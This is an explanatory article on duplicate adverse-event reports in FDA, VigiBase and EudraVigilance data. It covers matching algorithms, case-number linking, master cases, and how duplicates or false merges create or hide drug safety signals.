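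The algorithm automates this search. A text-mining program called ETHER first extracts clinical details and dates from each narrative. The algorithm then compares pairs of reports on the structured fields and the extracted details. Reviewers working by hand don't necessarily check two of these, the patient's family history and any patient or report number in the text. For age, the algorithm compares dates of birth first, then the ages in the fields and narratives.

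The method follows Fellegi and Sunter's principles, so a detail from the narrative can contribute to the match score like any other field. A report number that appears in both narratives should raise the score a lot, since unrelated reports almost never share one. The first version, from 2017, also calculated a separate confidence value from hand-written rules, used mainly to remove false alarms.

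Like the older vigiMatch, the algorithm assumes that fields are independent. Narratives can violate this assumption because they often repeat information from other fields. If two reports list liver failure as the reaction and both narratives describe it, the algorithm may count the same match twice.

### Little gain from the text

The researchers first tested the algorithm in 2017 on known duplicates from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which holds drug reports, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

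| | Vaccine reports | Drug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77% | 13% |
| Precision | 95% | 100% |

The narratives did not improve the automatic results in either database. The researchers still considered them essential, because reviewers would check the highest-ranked pairs by hand and need the text to decide whether they were duplicates.

High precision is of little use when recall is low. On the drug data, the algorithm made no false merges, but it missed 87% of the known duplicate pairs, so most of the duplicates would still have been counted.

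It isn't clear why the text added so little. Part of the reason may be that narratives overlap with the fields, since a repeated detail adds no new evidence. Text should help more when a field is blank. In the FDA sample that Janiczak and colleagues studied, 72 reports had a blank age field but gave the age in the narrative, and 48 had the same gap for sex. When the researchers filled these gaps by hand, the share of duplicate sets that agreed rose by 14 percentage points for age and 12 for sex. But only three more of the 237 sets agreed on all seven items, because most sets also disagreed on something else.

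### Six months with the FDA's reviewers

The 2022 paper describes a trial from October 2020 to April 2021 in which the FDA invited about 60 safety reviewers to upload case series from their daily work to an internal website. The tool returned each file with two extra columns, one showing the algorithm's suggested groups of duplicates and one for the reviewer's own verdicts. Twenty reviewers uploaded 58 files of 11 to 5,700 reports each and gave feedback on 27. Across the 26 files with verdicts, recall averaged 71% and precision 67%.

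The results behind these averages varied widely from file to file. The algorithm was perfect or nearly perfect on two files and did very well on three more, while two others contained no duplicates. The standard deviation was above 30 percentage points for both measures, so with only 26 files, each average is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. Precision fell sharply in files with more than 800 reports, as expected given the number of unrelated pairs they contain.

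The recall figure is probably too high. Reviewers could see the algorithm's suggestions when they gave their verdicts, and a duplicate that both the reviewer and the algorithm overlooked does not count as a miss. Reviewers were instructed to give a verdict on every report, but Kreimeyer and colleagues note that they often used the tool for a quick check of long lists. Reviewers gave no feedback on the five largest files.

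Both measures also count pairs, which gives large groups more weight. Suppose a file contains one case with 21 reports, the size of the largest set that Janiczak and colleagues found, and ten cases with two reports each. The large group contains 210 pairs and the ten small ones contain 10 altogether. An algorithm that found only the large group would have a recall of 95%, but would leave 21 apparent cases, almost double the true number of 11. Six of the files in the trial had more than 1,000 duplicate pairs each, and one had 4,329.

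One of the researchers reviewed the false alarms in eight files with poor results, 331 reports in all. About 290 had at least one detail that clearly did not match, most commonly clinical events (173 reports), sex (88), dates (73) or age (72). Sixty-two reports contained too little information to support a match. In 13 reports, the same narrative described several patients in a group, and only the patient number differed. An embedding would not help distinguish these, because their texts are almost identical. The categories evidently overlap, since the counts add up to more than 331.

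The reviewers asked for firm rules that would hide any pair with different dates of birth or countries. Such rules would remove many false alarms but would also hide a few true duplicates. In Janiczak and colleagues' sample, a rule on country would have split 3% of the duplicate sets, and a similar rule on sex would have split 6%.

Overall, the reviewers were fairly confident in the algorithm and said they were likely to use it again. They disagreed about whether it saved time or found duplicates they would have missed. They accepted it more readily than another FDA algorithm for assessing whether a drug had caused the reaction. One reason may be that a reviewer can check a suggested duplicate by reading two reports, whereas it is often impossible to say definitely whether a drug caused a reaction.

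### The two FDA reference sets

Researchers have also used the FDA's labelled duplicates to test other systems. Barrett and colleagues measured vigiMatch's recall on two FDA reference sets, called Gold and Silver. The Gold set comes from 12 case series with about 2,300 reports. Two safety reviewers labelled each report, and a third settled any disagreements. The Silver set comes from 26 case series with more than 10,000 reports. The FDA's algorithm found the duplicates, and a single reviewer checked them.

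The Gold set closely matches the sample that Janiczak and colleagues describe, both in size and in the labelling procedure. If the two are the same, the set is less varied than it seems. Two of the 12 reviews, on a pain drug and a neurology drug, supplied 54% of all the duplicates. The share of duplicates also differed widely between reviews:

| Field of medicine | Type of harm | Reports | Duplicates | Products on the market |
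|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | Heart | 54 | 94% | 33 |
| Neurology | Birth defects | 199 | 72% | 35 |
| Pain | Metabolism and nutrition | 506 | 69% | 50 |
| Rheumatology | Immune system | 491 | 31% | 1 |
| Diabetes | Metabolism and nutrition | 204 | 15% | 13 |
| Urology | Eye | 101 | 0% | 1 |

The three reviews with the most duplicates all concerned drugs with many competing versions, which fits the explanation that several companies submit the same published case. However, the share of duplicates was twice as high for a rheumatology drug with only one version as for the diabetes drugs, which had 13 versions. No single correction factor could therefore convert the number of reports into the number of cases.

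The Silver set is very probably the 26 labelled files from the trial, because Barrett and colleagues mention that Kreimeyer and colleagues used the same data. If so, it should also include some duplicates that reviewers found without the algorithm's help, since otherwise the algorithm's recall in the trial would have been 100%. But the labels probably still favour the kind of duplicates that record linkage finds, and vigiMatch works on similar principles.

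Barrett and colleagues received both sets without any pairs labelled as non-duplicates, so the sets can be used to measure recall but not precision. The researchers could find only 131 Gold pairs and 555 Silver pairs in VigiBase, and they warn that they may have matched some identification numbers wrongly. The final test included only about 65 Gold pairs, so a recall near 50% is uncertain by 12 percentage points either way.

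### From case series to the whole database

Duplicates are much easier to find in a case series than in a whole database. The 12 reviews in the sample by Janiczak and colleagues contain about 350,000 pairs of reports, of which at least 1,281, or about one in 270, were duplicates. A pair therefore needs only about 8 points to reach even odds of being a duplicate, compared with about 30 in VigiBase, though a shared drug or reaction no longer counts as evidence.

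FAERS contained 20,328,575 reports in June 2026, according to *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, a study of prostate cancer drugs. That many reports form about 207 trillion possible pairs, compared with about 39,000 in a case series of 281 reports, the median size in the trial. The trial's 67% precision is therefore very weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on the full database.

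Computing time also limits duplicate detection. In VigiBase, vigiMatch compares about 70 million pairs a second, and at that speed a full comparison of FAERS would take 34 days. Janiczak and colleagues consider comparing the embeddings of all pairs of narratives impractical for now because so many reports arrive each day.

The FDA nevertheless plans to search the whole database. The US government's inventory of AI projects includes an entry from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, titled *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*. It describes a version of the algorithm for all past and incoming FAERS reports. Development began in September 2024. The entry lists the stage as "Implementation and Assessment" but gives no implementation date or error rates. This version is meant to support data mining,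 in which computers search the reports for unusual patterns. Errors have different consequences in data mining, because reviewers cannot check every link across millions of reports before it affects the statistics.

The FDA's public data leave out the narratives, so outside researchers usually rely on case numbers to remove duplicates. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, for example, follows an FDA recommendation to keep only the newest report for each case number. This removes earlier versions of a report that the FDA has already linked, but if two reports of the same case have different case numbers, both remain. A paper can therefore truthfully describe its data as deduplicated without having searched for unlinked duplicates.

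The prostate cancer study used openFDA, a public interface to the agency's data. openFDA marks some reports as suspected duplicates, and the researchers repeated their analysis without them. This check is sensible, but it can remove only the duplicates that the FDA has already recognised.

### One device failure, several records

The FDA receives over two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices and publishes them in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, MAUDE has a separate record for each source that reports an event, so a failure reported by a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient has four records. The downloadable data contain 23.6 million records up to the end of 2025.

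The law requires some of this duplication. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains whom hospitals and importers must notify:

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other user facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | No requirement |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer |

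Manufacturers must report to the FDA, while patients and doctors may choose to. Suppose an infusion pump stops in a hospital and the patient dies. The hospital and the manufacturer must both report the death to the FDA, and a report from the family would make a third record. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital only has to tell the manufacturer, so there may be just one record. Raw counts of records may therefore exaggerate deaths relative to injuries.

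Some fields in MAUDE help connect these records. One shows whether a hospital or importer has sent the FDA a separate report of the same event, but it does not identify that report. Counting the records with a "yes" in this field would give a rough idea of how common such duplicates are. A flag on distributors' reports shows when a manufacturer's report followed. Follow-up reports should cause less trouble than they do in drug databases, because they keep the original report number and the FDA adds the new information to the existing record.

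Matching is harder for outsiders because the FDA must remove the names of reporters and hospitals from the public data, and it also redacts serial numbers. A serial number identifies one physical device, so two reports with the same number and the same date of event would almost certainly describe the same failure. The public data contain identifiers for the device model, but FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that not all reports include them and that the agency has not validated them. Most of the main record is blank in voluntary reports and in hospitals' reports of malfunctions.

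A shared problem type is also often weak evidence that two reports are duplicates. In device reports that the FDA received between late April and late August 2026, the most common problem code was "Failure to Osseointegrate" (an implant did not fuse with the bone), which appeared 172,790 times. If each of these was a separate report, about 15 billion pairs of reports would share this code, nearly all of them about different patients. As with vaccines, a matching algorithm would have to rely on dates, patient details and the narrative.

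MAUDE's search page lists a report once for each device involved, which could also lead to overcounting. The effect on the total is small, since the downloadable files contain 23.67 million device entries for 23.64 million reports, a difference of 0.2%.

The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate how often a device fails, track changes over time or compare devices. It cites missing reports, inaccurate reports, unproven causes and the lack of data on how often people use each device. It does not cite duplicates, and neither of its guides estimates how common duplicates are. Even with every duplicate removed, MAUDE could not produce failure rates because the other problems would remain.

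### Records that cover many events

From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known device problems in quarterly spreadsheets instead of one at a time. This programme, called Alternative Summary Reporting, produced over six million records, which the FDA did not publish until 2019. They are still not in MAUDE, but the agency offers them as separate files.

In 2017 the FDA began to require a companion report in MAUDE that gave the number of events in each spreadsheet. If a manufacturer's spreadsheet listed 400 events, an analyst who counts MAUDE records would find only one, while adding up the event totals in MAUDE would give the correct 400. Adding the events in the spreadsheet to that total would give 800. The FDA warns of this double counting, and also warns that a supplement to an earlier summary report can cause an event to be counted twice.

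Summary reports continued after 2019. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions under a voluntary programme, and MAUDE has one field that marks a report as a summary and another for the number of events it covers. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found many of these reports unreliable. About 11% of them wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study also found that manufacturers were relying more on summary reports, and that the FDA had allowed some of them through exemptions it never made public.

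Even a perfect duplicate detector would not have found the missing events, because a single summary report described several events. Duplicates raise a raw MAUDE total and summary reports lower it, so the two errors partly cancel out, by an unknown amount. Removing only the duplicates could therefore make the total less accurate.

Summary reports are also hard to match. According to Kenner, 57% of those in the study described an event "without identified device or use problem", and 38% listed "insufficient information" as the device problem. Even a detailed summary and an individual report can't always be labelled "same event" or "different events". If a hospital separately reports one of the 400 failures, its report overlaps with the summary but does not duplicate it. If hospitals reported all 400, linking their reports to the summary under the transitive rule would merge 400 events into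 one.

### Devices that use AI

None of the fields that the FDA lists for MAUDE shows whether a device uses AI. Counting reports on AI-enabled devices therefore requires a separate list of these devices, which has to be matched to MAUDE by brand name, product code or marketing application number. A report can be left out of the count if its entry in one of these fields is missing or wrong.

The problem codes do little to identify reports that involve AI. In the same four months of 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times and "Computer Operating System Problem" 16,052 times, but neither code distinguishes AI from ordinary software. A report of an AI system misreading a scan might instead fall under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", the second most common code, with 156,996 uses. That code also covers wrong readings from devices without AI.

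Software may also make it harder to separate duplicates from similar events. A faulty update can cause the same failure in many hospitals on the same day, and the manufacturer may describe each case in the same words. Those reports would match in product, date, problem and much of the narrative, but they would describe different patients. The public data lack the hospital names and serial numbers that would distinguish them.

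### One system for all reports

In 2026 the FDA began to merge its databases. It launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. Before then, the FDA handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of roughly $37 million a year. AEMS started with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products. The FDA planned to add medical devices, food and tobacco by the end of May.

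The move may have taken longer for devices. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. The two systems may also have run side by side for a time.

A merged system could make some duplicates easier to find. If a prefilled injection pen jams, for example, one person might report the drug and another the device, and the two reports could end up in different databases. A search of AEMS could find both. But the merger also brings together duplicates that were in separate databases, and these will inflate the AEMS total unless the FDA links them.

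AEMS also publishes reports in real time, whereas the FDA used to release them quarterly. Researchers and the public see new reports sooner, but the FDA has less time to find duplicates before publication. A sudden rise in the number of reports could come from several accounts of one case, and the number could fall again once the FDA links them.

The FDA says AEMS will have better analytics and AI tools to redact and digitize reports. Neither its overview of the system nor its launch announcement mentions duplicates. Companies have also had to move their drug reports to a newer international standard, E2B(R3), which the FDA has accepted since January 2024. It allowed the older version only until the end of September 2026. A common format makes reports easier to compare, although companies can still fill it in differently.

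## EudraVigilance: shared case numbers and rules for linking reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected drug reactions. EU law requires drug companies and national regulators to help the agency find duplicates in it. To reduce the need for matching, each case also gets a number that every later copy should keep.

### One number for every copy

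The number is part of E2B, the data standard to which American companies have also had to move. The current version has been mandatory for reports to EudraVigilance since 30 June 2022, according to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance*. ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation, sets out the rules in ICH's *ICSR Implementation Guide* (2013). ("ICSR" stands for individual case safety report.)

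A report in this format has one field for the sender's own case number and another for the worldwide case number. The organisation that creates the first electronic report enters the same number in both. Anyone who passes the report on puts their own number in the first field but must never change the second. Another field lists every other number the case has had, and ICH expects each sender to pass on the whole list and add the previous sender's number to it.

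Suppose company A receives a report from a French doctor and creates case FR-A-12345. It sends the report to the EMA and to its partner, company B, which forwards it to the EMA as FR-B-678. Both copies have FR-A-12345 as their worldwide case number, so the agency can link them without comparing ages, dates or drugs.

This works only for copies of the same electronic report. If the information comes from a paper form or a journal article, the sender creates a new worldwide number. Five companies that sell the same generic drug can therefore each enter the same published case and, within the rules, create five worldwide numbers for one patient. A patient and a doctor who report the same reaction separately will also create two numbers.

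The list of earlier numbers can also fail, because it is compulsory only if the sender has indicated that earlier numbers exist. A sender who overlooks them can leave it empty. Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes how some companies also created duplicates by downloading reports from the revamped database and resubmitting "improved versions" that contained no new information from the original source.

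The EU also tried to prevent duplicates by shortening the route reports take. Since 22 November 2017, companies have sent reports to EudraVigilance instead of to national regulators, and the European Medicines Agency forwards them where necessary. In its 2017 guideline on duplicates, the agency expected this change to reduce duplicates significantly but not eliminate them.

### How far the copies spread

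The copying is still extensive worldwide. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues, 2022) gave the first figures on it. Seven drug companies, which supply about 20% of the reports in the FDA's drug database, counted how many regulators they had sent each report to, mostly from 2018 to 2020. The study covered only expedited reports, which companies must send promptly rather than save for a periodic summary. It counted each version of a case separately, because follow-up information produces a new version and regulators have different rules about which versions they want.

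The companies sent 2,539,802 versions in 7,602,678 submissions, so each version went to an average of 3.0 regulators. Serious or unexpected reactions went to about four regulators on average, and cases from the medical literature to about six. In data from the five companies that supplied the full distribution, 12.4% of versions went to ten or more regulators, and these versions made up about 40% of submissions. The EMA counts as one recipient in these figures, so the average of 3.0 already reflects the shorter European route.

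The recipients varied a lot. Among versions that went to exactly three regulators, one company's most common combination was Canada, the EMA and the United States (24%). Another company sent 65% of such versions to the EMA, North Macedonia and South Korea. A third company's most common combination was Azerbaijan, Ukraine and the United States (only 12%).

The copies also diverge as cases are updated. Nearly all recipients were up to date at the first version, but by the sixth, about 30% of the median company's recipients were missing at least one version, with a range across companies from about 10% to over 50%. This is probably because a case can stop meeting one regulator's reporting criteria while still meeting another's, although van Stekelenborg and colleagues call their explanations somewhat speculative.

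This drift makes matching harder, because the first and sixth versions of a case may differ on the reaction, its seriousness and the outcome even if both were accurate when the company sent them. An intact worldwide number would still link them.

The study did not measure how often two copies reached the same database without a link, so none of these figures is a duplication rate. It also left out what regulators and partner companies did with their copies, so the true spread is wider. *Modernizing ICSR Management*, from TransCelerate, the industry group that organised the study, mentions a case study in which one report turned into more than 200.

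The researchers also compared the companies' own databases. Five companies supplied about 1.7 million worldwide case numbers, and only about 2% appeared in more than one database. This probably understates the overlap, because the comparison could find only copies that had kept the same number. If all five companies had entered the same journal article independently, it would have counted as five cases. Overlap also depends on which companies market drugs together. At three of the companies, 13% to 28% of the numbers came from a regulator, a partner or another outside organisation.

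TransCelerate funded the study, and most of the authors worked for drug companies, which would save money if they had to send fewer reports. This probably matters little for the counts, which are simple, although the underlying data are confidential. It matters more for the proposed remedies, which include a common set of reporting rules and a shared system that holds each report once for both companies and regulators. Either would require regulators to give up some control over what they collect, and the researchers expect agreement to take a long time.

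### How often the numbers are right

A shared case number is good evidence, but not proof, that two reports belong together. Barrett and colleagues searched VigiBase for reports that listed another report's number among their earlier case numbers. In a preliminary check, they estimated that 76% of the links inferred this way were correct.

Different senders use similar numbering schemes, so unrelated cases can have the same number. The researchers therefore accepted only numbers that began with one of 30 prefixes that clearly indicate a country, such as "DE-" or "GB-". With this restriction, they could link only about 65,000 pairs in a database of 36 million reports. It is unclear whether the 76% applies before or after the restriction.

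Because duplicate pairs are so rare in VigiBase, a link that is right three times in four is still very strong evidence, worth more than 30 points on the match score, compared with about 12 for a shared date of onset. The 2025 version of vigiMatch therefore counts such a link as evidence but does not accept it automatically.

The larger limitation is that few duplicates are linked. In the tests of the new version's precision, the reviewing doctor confirmed 146 duplicate pairs, and only five had matching numbers. The algorithm would have found all five without the numbers. Finding the great majority of duplicates therefore still requires comparing the contents of the reports.

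### From suspicion to confirmation

The 2017 guideline explains how to do this. The revision history in EMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) lists no changes to it up to August 2025. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025) scheduled a draft of the parent chapter on case reports for the last quarter of 2026. In August 2026, EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still listed nothing under public consultation.

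According to Caetano's *Updates on EudraVigilance*, a companion guideline from July 2025 tells senders how to mask personal data, following an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor. This could make matching harder, because masking can remove details that distinguish patients. But common rules might also help, because differences between national privacy rules are one reason copies of the same case disagree.

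Under the 2017 guideline, every organisation that holds reports should treat each new one as a potential duplicate and check it on arrival. It should also search the whole database regularly, ideally every day, and check again when it investigates a possible new risk. The European Medicines Agency considers sorting a table by age, sex, suspected drugs and reactions enough for a small database. Comparing case numbers is a quick first step. In clinical trials, the protocol number and research centre are more reliable evidence.

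EudraVigilance is too large to search for duplicates by sorting a table. After the initial grouping by country, sex and age, its algorithm compares further details about the patient, reporter, drugs and reactions. The guideline gives no formula or error rates for this algorithm, so it cannot be compared with vigiMatch. The guideline recommends that organisations validate their algorithms and adjust them as the data change.

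Searches should also allow for an illness changing between reports. A rash in the first report may have become Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction, by the second. The agency suggests comparing broader groups of reactions when exact terms don't match.

A person then checks each suspected duplicate, and this check requires a well-documented case with a narrative. If the information is sparse or contradictory, the reviewer should ask the reporter or sender for more. If a legal deadline arrives first, the organisation enters the report as a valid case and keeps investigating. Reports stay separate if it remains uncertain whether they are duplicates.

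The standard also has a field for linking cases that are related but distinct. In the Norwegian test, vigiMatch wrongly flagged the dentist's reports on three patients as duplicates. If those reports had listed each other in this field, a reviewer could have seen at once that they described different patients.

Outsiders can report suspected duplicates by emailing the agency a list of case numbers, with one suspected group per row. The agency does not routinely send the result, so anyone who wants it has to ask.

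### Building the master case

Confirmed duplicates get a master case, a single record that represents all of them in any analysis. The guideline allows two ways of making one:

| | Promote an existing report | Create a new record |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide case number | Keeps that of the promoted report | Usually new |
| Original reports | The others become inactive but stay on file for audits | All stay open for follow-up, but analysts use only the master |
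| New information about an original | Staff add it to the master | The original updates automatically; staff update the master |
| Best suited to | Organisations that enter most reports by hand | Organisations that receive electronic reports from many senders |

EudraVigilance groups duplicate reports under a new master record. This leaves each original as the sender wrote it, but adds another worldwide number to a system that is supposed to have one per case. The master must therefore list the numbers of all the reports beneath it, so that someone with an older copy can still find it.

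Staff fill in the master with the most accurate and recent information. If only one report mentions paracetamol, they should include it, unless a later report states that the patient was not taking it. If one report says "liver injury" and another says "fulminant hepatitis", they may keep only the more specific term. They should not enter two conflicting doses in the dose fields, because that would distort the calculated total.

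When nobody can tell which value is right, staff may choose one or even enter an average, as long as the narrative explains the conflict. They should not do this automatically, particularly if the patient may have taken an overdose. An average can give the master a value that appears in none of the original reports, so another copy of the case might match an original better than it matches the master.

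Other organisations may hold the same duplicates. If both reports came from one sender, the agency notifies that sender, which merges them and sends a nullification, a message that withdraws the extra report. If they came from different senders, the agency does not have to tell either one. Companies can download the master report from EudraVigilance, but those that don't may leave their own copies unlinked and keep passing them on.

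### Undoing a wrong link

The guideline has no procedure for separating reports merged by mistake. It says only that a decision about whether reports are duplicates is valid "at this point in time" and that new information should trigger a new check.

In EudraVigilance, a correction should be fairly simple because the originals still exist. Staff could withdraw the master and remove the duplicate flags. Correction would be harder in a database that promotes one of the reports, since someone would have to work out which details in the surviving record belong to the second patient. If the organisation has already sent a nullification, it would presumably also have to resubmit the report it withdrew.

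These difficulties support the rule that uncertain reports should stay separate. A false merge is also hard to notice, because analysts see only the master and have little reason to open the reports beneath it. Missed links can persist too. When reviewers decide that two reports are not duplicates, they record the decision so that the regular searches don't raise the pair again. If they were wrong, the pair may stay unlinked until one of the senders supplies new information.

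## What duplicates and false merges do to safety signals

Missed links and false merges do most of their damage when a computer counts the reports. Drug databases contain almost nothing about people who took a drug without problems, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a drug causes a harm. Computers instead look for disproportionality, where a harm appears with one drug more often than expected from the reports on other drugs. Such an excess may be a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed connection between the drug and the harm and deserves review.

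Many side effects come to light only after a drug is approved. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, found that 25.5% of the drug–reaction links in EU product information were identified after the drug went on sale. They also note that current search methods produce many false alerts, which take regulators time and money to check.

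### From four counts to an alert

For each drug and each harm, the computer sorts all reports into four groups:

| | Reports with the harm | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the harm's share of the drug's reports with its share of all other reports:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the harm is no more common with this drug than with others. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, define the ratio the other way round, as the drug's share of reports with the harm divided by its share of reports without it. The two versions are nearly equal for rare harms and rarely reported drugs. The reporting odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, compares odds instead of shares and is the same in both directions.

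A high ratio can be a coincidence, so analysts usually add other conditions. A common rule, which *Severe cutaneous adverse reactions to anti-osteoporosis drugs* applies to the FDA's data, requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from what one would expect if the drug and the harm were unrelated. In that case, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in 20. With *N* for the total number of reports, the formula is

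$$\chi^2=\frac{N\left(|ad-bc|-N/2\right)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

The *N*/2 is Yates's correction, which lowers the result when counts are small. Not all studies use it, but *Disproportionality analysis of sex-stratified adverse event signals in growth impairment* does.

Ratios become very unstable when there are few reports. If one would expect 0.01 reports of a harm with a drug, a single report gives a ratio of 100. The Information Component, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses, deals with this by adding a half to both the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*:

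$$\text{IC}=\log_2\frac{O+0.5}{E+0.5},\qquad E=\frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{N}$$

The single report now gives a ratio of only 1.5/0.51, or about 3. With 1,000 reports where 10 were expected, the ratio would barely change, from 100 to 95. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls estimates towards "no association" when there is little evidence behind them. The centre flags a drug and harm only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the Information Component is above zero. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) points out that such precautions can miss weaker signals.

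### One report more or less

Suppose a drug has 99 reports, and two of them describe liver failure. Other drugs together have 100,000 reports, of which 500 describe liver failure. Then a second company submits a copy of one of the two reports under a new case number, and nobody notices.

| | Without the duplicate | With the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Liver failure with the drug | 2 of 99 | 3 of 100 |
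| Liver failure with other drugs | 500 of 100,000 | 500 of 100,000 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Chi-square | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Signal under the common rule? | No | Yes |
| Information Component | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | −1.3 | −0.2 |

The ratio was already above 2, but the duplicate raised both the count and chi-square above their thresholds. Without Yates's correction, chi-square would have been 4.6 before the duplicate and 12.5 after it, so only the three-report minimum would have prevented a false alert before the duplicate was added.

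The Information Component is less sensitive to duplicates here because shrinkage keeps the lower end of its interval below zero when there is one duplicate. A second duplicate would raise the lower end to about 0.4 and trigger an alert.

Now suppose the three reports describe three different patients, so 3 of 100 is the correct count. If an algorithm wrongly merges two of them, the count falls to 2 of 99 and a real signal disappears. The same two columns show this change when read from right to left. An analyst who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the third report is a duplicate or describes a separate patient.

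Duplicates can create signals even when they are spread evenly. If every report in the first column existed twice, the drug would have 4 reports of liver failure among 198, and other drugs would have 1,000 among 200,000. The ratio would still be 4.0, but chi-square would rise to 6.4 and the drug would meet the common rule. The formulas treat every report as independent evidence, so copies make the result look more certain than it is.

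Copies among the other drugs' reports have the opposite effect. They raise the expected count, which can hide a signal. Janiczak and colleagues call hidden signals the more insidious error, but hiding one this way takes many more duplicates. To push chi-square below 4 in the second column, about 260 of the liver failure reports on other drugs would need an extra copy, whereas a single false merge among the drug's own reports is enough.

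Hundreds of duplicate reports of one harm are plausible, and if they named one drug, they could delay the signal for another in the same way that genuine reports can. Fusaroli and colleagues give an example involving rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, a known cause, account for 43% of rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. Because of the statin reports, the antidepressant venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010, when it would otherwise have stood out in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

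### Signals made of copies

Hauben, Reich and colleagues (2007) describe the best-known real case in *‘Extreme Duplication’ in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database*. During a demonstration of commercial data-mining software at their company, they found a large signal for one drug and one harm, but most of the reports behind it were duplicates. This surprised them because the software already included procedures to detect duplicates.

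In 2022, Tian and colleagues published an analysis of FDA reports on a group of cancer drugs, from which they had removed duplicates by identification number. For one of the drugs, niraparib, they found 16 reports of lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a lung disease that affects about five women in a million, and a reporting odds ratio of 471. Staff at GSK, which sells niraparib, then investigated the reports and published a commentary, *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors* (Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues, 2023).

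The GSK team's own search of the FDA's public website found 14 reports. Commercial software based on the hit-miss model, which also underlies vigiMatch, reduced these to six. The team then obtained details of the six through a freedom of information request. All listed the same batch of niraparib, the same treatment dates and the same six other cancer drugs. Niraparib's manufacturer had submitted one report, and other companies had submitted the other five because the patient had also taken their drugs. Three of the six gave no age or date of onset, which may be why the software failed to link them.

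Schilder and colleagues concluded that all 16 reports probably described one patient. GSK had an interest in this conclusion, but the shared batch number and dates are hard to explain any other way. The evidence is weaker for the ten reports that the team examined in less detail, although GSK's own database contained only one such case.

Removing every duplicate would have left one report instead of 16, but the odds ratio would still have been about 29 because the disease is so rare. The three-report minimum would have excluded this result, and the half-report correction would have reduced the ratio to about 3. The niraparib analysis therefore needed a safeguard against small counts as well as duplicate removal.

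In *More extreme duplication in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System*, Hung, Hauben and colleagues (2022) looked for duplicate reports from the medical literature using the field in which companies cite the published article. Companies write the same citation in different ways, so the researchers first converted the citations to a standard format. After this step, a computer could split 94% of them into author, title and journal, up from 62%. The researchers then merged citations that differed by only a few characters.

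In the examples of extreme duplication that Hung and colleagues found, between 66% and 87% of the reports were duplicates, with a median of 72%. Many concerned drug abuse and dependence. This range seems to describe only the worst examples, because Hung and colleagues define extreme duplication as more than half of the reports being duplicates, but Kiguba and colleagues present it as the rate for literature reports in early 2021. Reports that cite the same article are also not necessarily duplicates, since one article may describe several patients.

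Removing records by case number misses these copies. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a 2026 study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, removed 3.4 million of 21.6 million FDA records this way. *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* excluded all literature reports because some cases appeared up to ten times. This removed only 2–3% of the records, but they included every literature case that appeared just once.

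### Where removal barely matters

Large case counts are much more robust. If a share *f* of a drug's reports of a harm are duplicates, removing them multiplies the ratio by roughly 1 − *f*. (This assumes that the drug's other reports and the background stay the same.) The review by Kiguba and colleagues gives two counts that can be compared with the niraparib case:

| Drug and harm | Reports | After removing duplicates | Original ratio needed to stay at 2 or above |
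|---|---|---|---|
| Clozapine and inflammation of the heart muscle (VigiBase) | 3,572 | 3,285 | 2.2 |
| Quinine and low blood platelets (FDA) | 141 | 113 | 2.5 |
| Niraparib and lymphangioleiomyomatosis (FDA) | 16 | 1 | 32 |

The quinine duplicates exaggerated the signal, but the remaining 113 reports are a substantial case series, and doctors have long known that quinine can cause this reaction. The same goes for clozapine. In cases like these, removing duplicates changes the numbers but rarely affects the decision.

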